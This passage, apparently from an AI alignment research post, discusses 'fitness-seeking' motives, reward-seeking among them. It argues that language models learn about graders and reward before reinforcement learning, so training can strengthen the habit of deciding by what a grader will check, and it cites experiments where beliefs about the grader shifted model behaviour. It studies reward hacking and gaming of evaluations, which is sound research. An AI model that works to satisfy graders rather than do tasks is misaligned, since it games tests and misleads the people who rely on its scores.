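Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives to do well in training and evaluation, including reward-seeking. It describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. The experiments fit that description fairly well, since beliefs about the grader have large effects in some models and tests and small effects in others, and the effect grew as o3's training continued.

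### Reading about the grader

The name "fitness-seeking" comes from biology, but our ancestors could not seek fitness in this sense because they had no concept of it. A language model's pretraining text, however, discusses tests, graders and reward, and its working files may include the grading program. Even before reinforcement learning begins, the model can therefore decide what to do by predicting what a grader is likely to check, and training can strengthen this way of deciding whenever it leads to a higher score. The reasons for denying that minds compute fitness are also weaker for language models, because predicting what a grader will check is useful in coding, mathematics and conversation, and a score usually arrives at the end of a task.

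Very few people try to maximise their inclusive fitness, even though people now know about it. They learned about it only after selection had shaped their desires, and selection has had only a few generations to act on that knowledge. A language model learns about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training then has many opportunities to strengthen the model's use of that knowledge. Human indifference to inclusive fitness is therefore weak evidence that such a model will be indifferent to reward. The human case is more similar to that of the CoinRun agent, which had no concept of reward for training to strengthen.
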